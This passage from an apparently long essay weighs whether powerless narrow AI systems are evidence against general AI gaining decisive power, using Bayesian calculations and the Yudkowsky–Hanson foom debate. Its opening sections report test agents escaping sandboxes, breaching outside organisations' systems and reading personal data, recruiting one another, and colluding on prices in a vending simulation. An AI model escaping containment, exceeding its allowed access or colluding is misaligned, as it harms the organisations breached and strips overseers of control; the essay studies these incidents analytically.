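| Anthropic | Open by mistake | 6 runs out of 141,006 |
| AISI | Open on purpose | 10 runs out of 122 |

Anthropic's figure is about one run in 23,500. AISI's is about one in 12 overall and 9 in 43, or about one in five, for Mythos 5 alone. The rates depend more on the tests than on the models. Anthropic reviewed runs from a wide range of tests, whereas AISI set one hard challenge and gave every agent an open connection. The runs also weren't independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used its accounts. In OpenAI's tests, agents also recruited one another.

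### Reports since October 2026

On 15 October, India's computer security agency, Cert-In, said AI companies had told it that agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during tests. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read business records, including personal data, and that none of the organisations had noticed. Cert-In said that the security weaknesses were ordinary, but that AI found and exploited them faster and more thoroughly than human attackers do.

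Cert-In also found criminals using AI agents to attack Indian companies. Human operators set the goals of these attacks. The time the attacks took to do damage had fallen from a few days to a few hours, and much of that speed came from the agents.

In early November, the software company WorkOS traced a theft of customer records to an AI agent. It had noticed an unusual number of queries on 30 October and closed off public access to the affected tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) says that a security researcher came forward and said the agent had escaped from a test and was never meant to interact with WorkOS, though this explanation depends on the researcher's word.

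Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its agents. Google and Meta have also acknowledged incidents and, like Anthropic, blamed misconfigured tests.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

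On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly left its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened.

### Agents running a business

Carlsmith's list of skills includes hacking and business strategy. Barak and Edelman imagined a firm with an AI chief executive, and a few small experiments have since tested similar arrangements.

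Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. Employees talked it into so many discounts that it announced a plan to end them, but it was offering them again within days.

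Six months later, the shop had mostly stopped losing money, according to a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models were only part of the reason. The agent also had better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic thinks that making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped a great deal. Employees had also begun to tire of demanding discounts.

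Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and control spending. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the new chief executive approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive. The two agents ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. Both were willing to agree to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee told them that American law forbids such contracts.

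Simulations allow longer tests with newer models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and must handle late deliveries and suppliers that try to take advantage of it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a test from the summer of 2026 in which three models ran rival machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

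These results don't make a strong case for an AI chief executive. The shop's agents needed people to rescue them from bad deals, and a balance of $11,182 shows which model did best but doesn't show whether a competent person would have done better. The results also don't support Barak and Edelman's argument that AI will have little advantage in long-term decisions because the world is unpredictable. Selling an item below cost predictably loses money. A competent shopkeeper would have avoided most of these mistakes, so they show a lack of skill rather than a limit on what skill can achieve.

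### Why none of them gained lasting power

General agents have acted outside their assigned tasks, and some have pursued a task in ways nobody intended. No chess engine has done anything like this, as the objection from narrowness would lead one to expect. But none of the general agents gained lasting power, let alone decisive power.

One explanation is that the agents have enough access but aren't yet skilled enough to make full use of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found previously unknown security flaws, but they misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat and interfered with one another. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. If such errors held the agents back, better models could do much more with the same access. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and added that it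 might be the last one.

The other explanation is that existing defences work well. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, a public registry automatically removed Mythos 5's software about an hour after it was published, and AISI's staff shut down their tests the same morning. After each discovery, people closed off the routes the agent had used and tightened their controls, so the next agent faces better defences. Titotal uses odds chess to make a similar argument, that an AI that reveals itself early has to overcome a large disadvantage in resources.

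The record of detection weakens this second explanation. Hugging Face and WorkOS noticed that something was wrong, but the Indian organisations did not, nor did the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July. Much of the July attack also ended for a reason that had little to do with skill or resistance. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and activity fell after many of their runs terminated on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alarm.

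None of the agents is known to have sought lasting power, so their failure to gain it is weak evidence about what would happen if one tried. The evidence from AlphaFold is weak for the same reason, since DeepMind never tried to dominate anyone with it. But unlike DeepMind, these agents sought access and money during ordinary tests, without anyone giving them power as a goal.

Future tests could help show whether agents are limited mainly by their own skill or by the resistance they meet. If skill is the main limit, newer models should get further than older ones against the same defences. If resistance is the main limit, better monitoring and security should keep stopping agents even as the models improve. Comparing incidents from different companies can't settle this, because the models, defences and tasks all differ.

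## How far the narrow cases should move an estimate

Suppose someone thinks a far superhuman general agent has an even chance of gaining decisive power. They can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, to work out how far the record of chess engines, Go programs and AlphaFold should change that estimate.

Let H be the hypothesis that such an agent would gain decisive power. Let E be the fact that superhuman narrow systems gained none, either by themselves or for their operators. Then

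odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and the odds of H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, E is equally probable whether or not H is true, so it doesn't change the odds. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more E counts against H.

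### What each position implies

If even a far superhuman general agent would not gain decisive power, a chess engine almost certainly wouldn't, so P(E | not H) can be set at 1. The dispute is about P(E | H). From a starting probability of 50%, a value of 0.98 gives

0.98 / (0.98 + 1) ≈ 49.5%

while a value of 0.7 gives 0.7/1.7, or about 41%.

The figure of 0.98 fits the objection from narrowness, because an engine that can output only legal chess moves would have no power no matter what a general agent could achieve. The remaining 2% allows for an unforeseen route to power. The 0.7 figure fits the argument from operators. Defenders of that argument can say that if skill turned into power readily enough for H to be true, there was a 30% chance that some ambitious owner of a narrow system would already have used it to gain decisive power. The argument from diminishing returns doesn't provide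 a value, because it is based on how outcomes change with skill, not on E.

Both figures are illustrative, since nobody can measure P(E | H). But the choice between them matters less than one might expect, whatever the starting estimate:

| Probability of H before E | After E, if P(E \| H) is 0.98 | After E, if P(E \| H) is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.2% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 86.3% |

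For E to lower the probability from 50% to 10%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 1/9. Someone who believed H would have had to be 89% confident that a narrow system would give somebody decisive power. Bostrom's theory didn't imply this. He published his list of six superpowers in 2014, six years before AlphaFold's success at CASP14, and the item closest to protein folding was technology research as a whole. So his followers aren't inventing an excuse when they say they never expected a protein-folding program to take over.

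A ratio near 0.95 seems reasonable, which would put H at 48.7%. Chess engines barely lower the ratio. AlphaFold lowers it slightly, because ambitious people could use it for something that matters outside a game, but it does only one small part of scientific research.

Updating on E also risks counting it twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that the facts behind an analogy are usually part of what people already know, so they can't raise or lower a probability that already reflects them. Almost everyone who has an opinion about general AI formed it after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, knowing that Deep Blue had not gained power over anything. If that knowledge helped them arrive at 50%, they shouldn't now reduce their estimate to 41%. The calculation shows only how much higher their estimate would have been without the narrow cases.

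### Why ten systems are not ten observations

Narrow programs outdo people at many tasks, but each one counts fully as further evidence only if it is independent of the others. If ten systems were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 0.7, the ratios would multiply to 0.7^10, or about 0.03. The probability of H would fall from 50% to less than 3%.

This multiplication is valid only if each system's lack of power would be just as surprising to someone who already knew about the others. But all ten lack strategic awareness and any way to act outside their tasks. If that kept Stockfish powerless, it would keep the next engine powerless too. For two systems, the correct formula is

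P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

and the last factor may be close to 1.

A simple model shows what happens as the number of systems grows. Suppose that H is true, and that there is a 60% chance that narrow skill can't bring anyone decisive power, so that every narrow system stays powerless. In the other 40% of cases, each system independently has a 25% chance of staying powerless. The probability that n systems all do so is

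0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25ⁿ

For a single system this gives 0.7, as before.

| Number of powerless systems | H, if the systems were independent | H, if they may share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 32.9% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 37.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 37.5% |

The last column hardly changes after the third system. Additional cases make it more certain that narrow skill doesn't bring power, but they add no evidence about whether general skill does.

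Philosophers of physics have found a similar levelling-off in the evidence for Hawking radiation, a faint radiation that theory predicts black holes emit. Nobody can observe it directly, so physicists study laboratory systems that obey similar equations. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues calculated how much support several kinds of laboratory system could give to the prediction. The support grew with each new kind but approached a limit, and for some of the values they tried, it reached that limit after only three or four successful experiments.

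*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) argues that no number of laboratory systems can confirm a claim about black holes, because the inference assumes that the same equations describe both, which is part of what needs confirming. The argument from narrow AI has the same weakness. Even a hundred powerless narrow systems would not show that a general agent shares whatever kept them powerless.

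The narrow cases are still some evidence. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) gives a Bayesian account of ordinary analogies, in which even a slight link between two systems lets evidence about one support a claim about the other. Narrow and general systems share some features, including neural networks and learning by trial and error, so a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 would give the narrow cases too little weight. But a slight link gives only slight support, which a ratio near 0.95 represents fairly.

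### What the detailed results add

E is very coarse evidence, because it covers only whether narrow systems gave anyone decisive power. The same systems have produced much finer evidence about how results change with skill, thinking time and starting position, and this evidence is harder to dismiss on the grounds that the systems are narrow.

The finer evidence affects H indirectly, through the question of whether returns to skill in the wider world are high or low. Suppose that someone thinks the two equally likely, and gives H a probability of 70% if returns are high and 30% if they are low. Overall, that makes 50%. They then learn of a result in chess that is twice as probable if returns in the world are low. The probability of high returns falls to one third, and the probability of H becomes

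1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.3 ≈ 43%

A result twice as probable under high returns would raise it to 57%. So the finer evidence can move the estimate in either direction, whereas E can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Even proof that returns are low would not lower this person's estimate below 30%.

"Twice as probable" is generous for a chess result, since chess differs so much from the wider world. The results also point in different directions. Chess engines overcame much larger handicaps once they could model their opponents, which suggests that earlier tests had underestimated skill. General models have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them, as one would expect if people were already near a limit. AlphaFold has had little effect on medicine so far, mostly because of the other steps in drug discovery, so that result hardly bears on the question. Together,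 these results don't justify moving an estimate far in either direction.

### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky has used a narrow system as evidence about general AI. Starting in 2008, he debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a rapid jump in the intelligence of a single AI. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, Yudkowsky expected such a jump to take weeks or hours and to leave one system far ahead of everything else. Hanson expected growth to be spread across many AI systems and firms, which would improve by trading with one another.

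In 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that learned Go entirely by self-play and became superhuman in three days. Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that this favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to say that accumulated human knowledge would prevent sudden gains in ability, but AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge.

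Go programs went from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond all of them in about two years. Yudkowsky pointed out that one laboratory had reached that level with a simple design, although Hanson's view implied that a company would need specialised parts from many others. The programs also improved this quickly without redesigning themselves, though Yudkowsky had expected self-redesign to be the main cause of a jump.

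Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". But he argued that if progress was going to be slow and dependent on many suppliers even for general AI, AlphaGo's progress shouldn't have been so fast and self-contained.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that a narrow tool could improve quickly. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that far exceed people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience of software, most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and the hard part is managing the complexity. He cared about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He thought the best evidence would come from broad systems, such as the human brain and any artificial equivalent.

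Hanson's reply has the same form as the objection from narrowness. He says his theory already allowed for a fast narrow system, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who believes H says the same about a powerless chess engine. Each reply is only as strong as its claim about what the theory implied beforehand.

Hanson's claim is partly right. His theory was about broad ability, which a Go program doesn't have. But he had also argued more generally that design matters less than accumulated knowledge, and a program that did better after discarding that knowledge counts at least a little against that view. Yudkowsky admits that he was surprised too, and that he lost money betting that AlphaGo would improve more slowly. His surprise doesn't cancel the evidence, because a result can be improbable on both theories and still be more improbable on one.

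### What later systems showed

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the debate after GPT-4's release and counted AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky, but weighed two later developments against this. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and far more possible actions than Go, needed human games to get started. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a much more general system than any game program, on a large share of everything people have written. Human knowledge mattered a great deal for the systems that came closest to general AI.

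The review gave Hanson a slightly better record overall, mainly because progress had depended on enormous computing power, which Yudkowsky had expected to matter much less than better algorithms. It found the predictions about human knowledge too vague to favor either man. Some readers disagreed with its scoring. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had been clearly more accurate about how general AI designs would become, and Hanson about the importance of computing power and large investments. Another argued that imitating human text can't take a system far beyond people, and that AlphaGo Zero therefore remained important as proof that a system can improve very quickly by learning from its own play.

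That last point is somewhat stronger now than at the time of the review, because developers now train models to imitate human text and then apply a great deal of reinforcement learning. General models still start from human knowledge, as Hanson would expect, but part of their later training resembles AlphaGo Zero's.

The exchange also shows how easily a narrow case can make general AI look more alarming than it should. Someone who generalised from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 might have wrongly expected the first broadly capable systems to do without human knowledge. A Go program can generate unlimited games and score each one perfectly, and the mistake would have been to assume that the same approach would work equally well elsewhere.

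### Whether the cases can count for speed but not for power

Yudkowsky treats a Go program as evidence about how fast AI can improve. But when Sanders used AlphaZero to argue that superhuman skill has limits, Yudkowsky answered that chess is too simple to be a good guide. This looks like accepting narrow cases as evidence only when they are alarming.

The philosophy of analogy offers a defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by the philosopher Paul Bartha that a good argument from analogy has to meet two conditions:

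- In the known case, there must be a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the further feature that the argument projects onto the unknown case.
- The unknown case must not differ in any way that would break this connection.

Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon meets both conditions. Through his telescope, he saw points of light on the dark side of the line between lunar day and night. On Earth, mountains produce such points of light because their tops catch the sunlight before the valleys do, and light travels the same way on the moon.

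On this account, two cases can only be similar enough for a particular argument, because a difference that ruins one argument may be irrelevant to another. A Go program can be a good guide to how fast general AI might learn but a bad guide to how powerful it might be, if what made the program learn fast carries over to general AI and what kept it powerless doesn't.

The inference about power meets the first condition poorly. A chess engine is powerless because it lacks strategic awareness and the ability to act outside the game, and a far superhuman general agent would have both. The two share great skill, but that doesn't explain the engine's powerlessness, since an engine that played badly would be just as powerless.

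The inference about speed is stronger than the one about power, because general AI agents share the neural networks and trial-and-error training that caused AlphaGo Zero's rapid progress. This training works even if a system has no goals outside Go. Someone can therefore consistently accept AlphaGo Zero as evidence about speed and reject it as evidence about power.

But the same test exposes a weakness in the argument about speed. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly partly because it could practise quickly and always found out who had won, which isn't true of running a company or fighting a war. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and answers that people still took centuries to learn it. That shows how much faster a program can learn when practice is quick, but not how fast it would learn when practice is slow. The evidence about speed should therefore count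 mainly for activities with quick, reliable feedback, such as mathematics and programming.

The defence also doesn't cover Yudkowsky's claim that richer domains favour the stronger side. He needs that claim to reject Sanders's argument from AlphaZero, which is mainly about the returns to skill, but the evidence for the claim is mixed.

The same test applies to people who find the narrow cases reassuring. Anyone who agrees with Hanson that one narrow tool is weak evidence about general AI should also treat the tool's lack of power as weak evidence. It would be inconsistent to dismiss AlphaGo Zero's speed because it was only a Go program, and then take comfort in the fact that it did nothing beyond playing Go.

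### What direct evidence does to the analogy

Some ancient Moche pots from Peru have odd marks on their necks. Potters in the region today use similar marks to show who owns a pot when several of them share a kiln, so archaeologists inferred that the ancient marks had the same purpose. They had to rely on an analogy because they couldn't ask the people who made the pots. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, says that arguments from analogy are generally weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well enough for anything better.

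Direct findings can also end an analogy's usefulness. Physicists once developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a fluid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mary Hesse held that the comparison became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved.

For most of the history of this dispute, no general agents existed, and narrow systems were among the few sources of evidence. Now general agents exist, and some have broken into other organisations' computers during tests. If D stands for what such agents have done, the full calculation is

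odds of H after D and E = odds of H before × P(D | H) / P(D | not H) × P(E | H and D) / P(E | not H and D)

The last fraction measures how much the narrow cases should still change the estimate after the direct evidence, D, has been counted. It moves closer to 1, which means no change, as D answers the questions people had used the narrow cases to answer. For example, someone might once have treated a chess engine's good behaviour as evidence that skilled systems keep to their tasks. Once they have seen general agents stray from theirs, the engine gives them no further evidence on that question.

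The agents' behaviour doesn't settle H, however. P(D | H) and P(D | not H) may not be very different, because the agents sought access they weren't supposed to have, which fits H, but gained no lasting power, which fits its denial. Today's agents are also only an analogy for a far superhuman one. They have some strategic awareness, but they made mistakes that a far more skilled agent presumably wouldn't make. Chess engines are far more skilled than humans but have no strategic awareness, and no system has yet combined that level of skill with strategic awareness.

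Direct evidence therefore displaces some of the narrow evidence more than the rest. It makes E nearly irrelevant, because an agent that can act in the world is a much better test of whether skill brings power than a program that can't. But chess engines are still among the clearest examples of skill far beyond the best people. Until general agents reach that level in activities such as strategy or persuasion, the engines' games will remain useful evidence about how much such an advantage helps, even though chess is only a board game.
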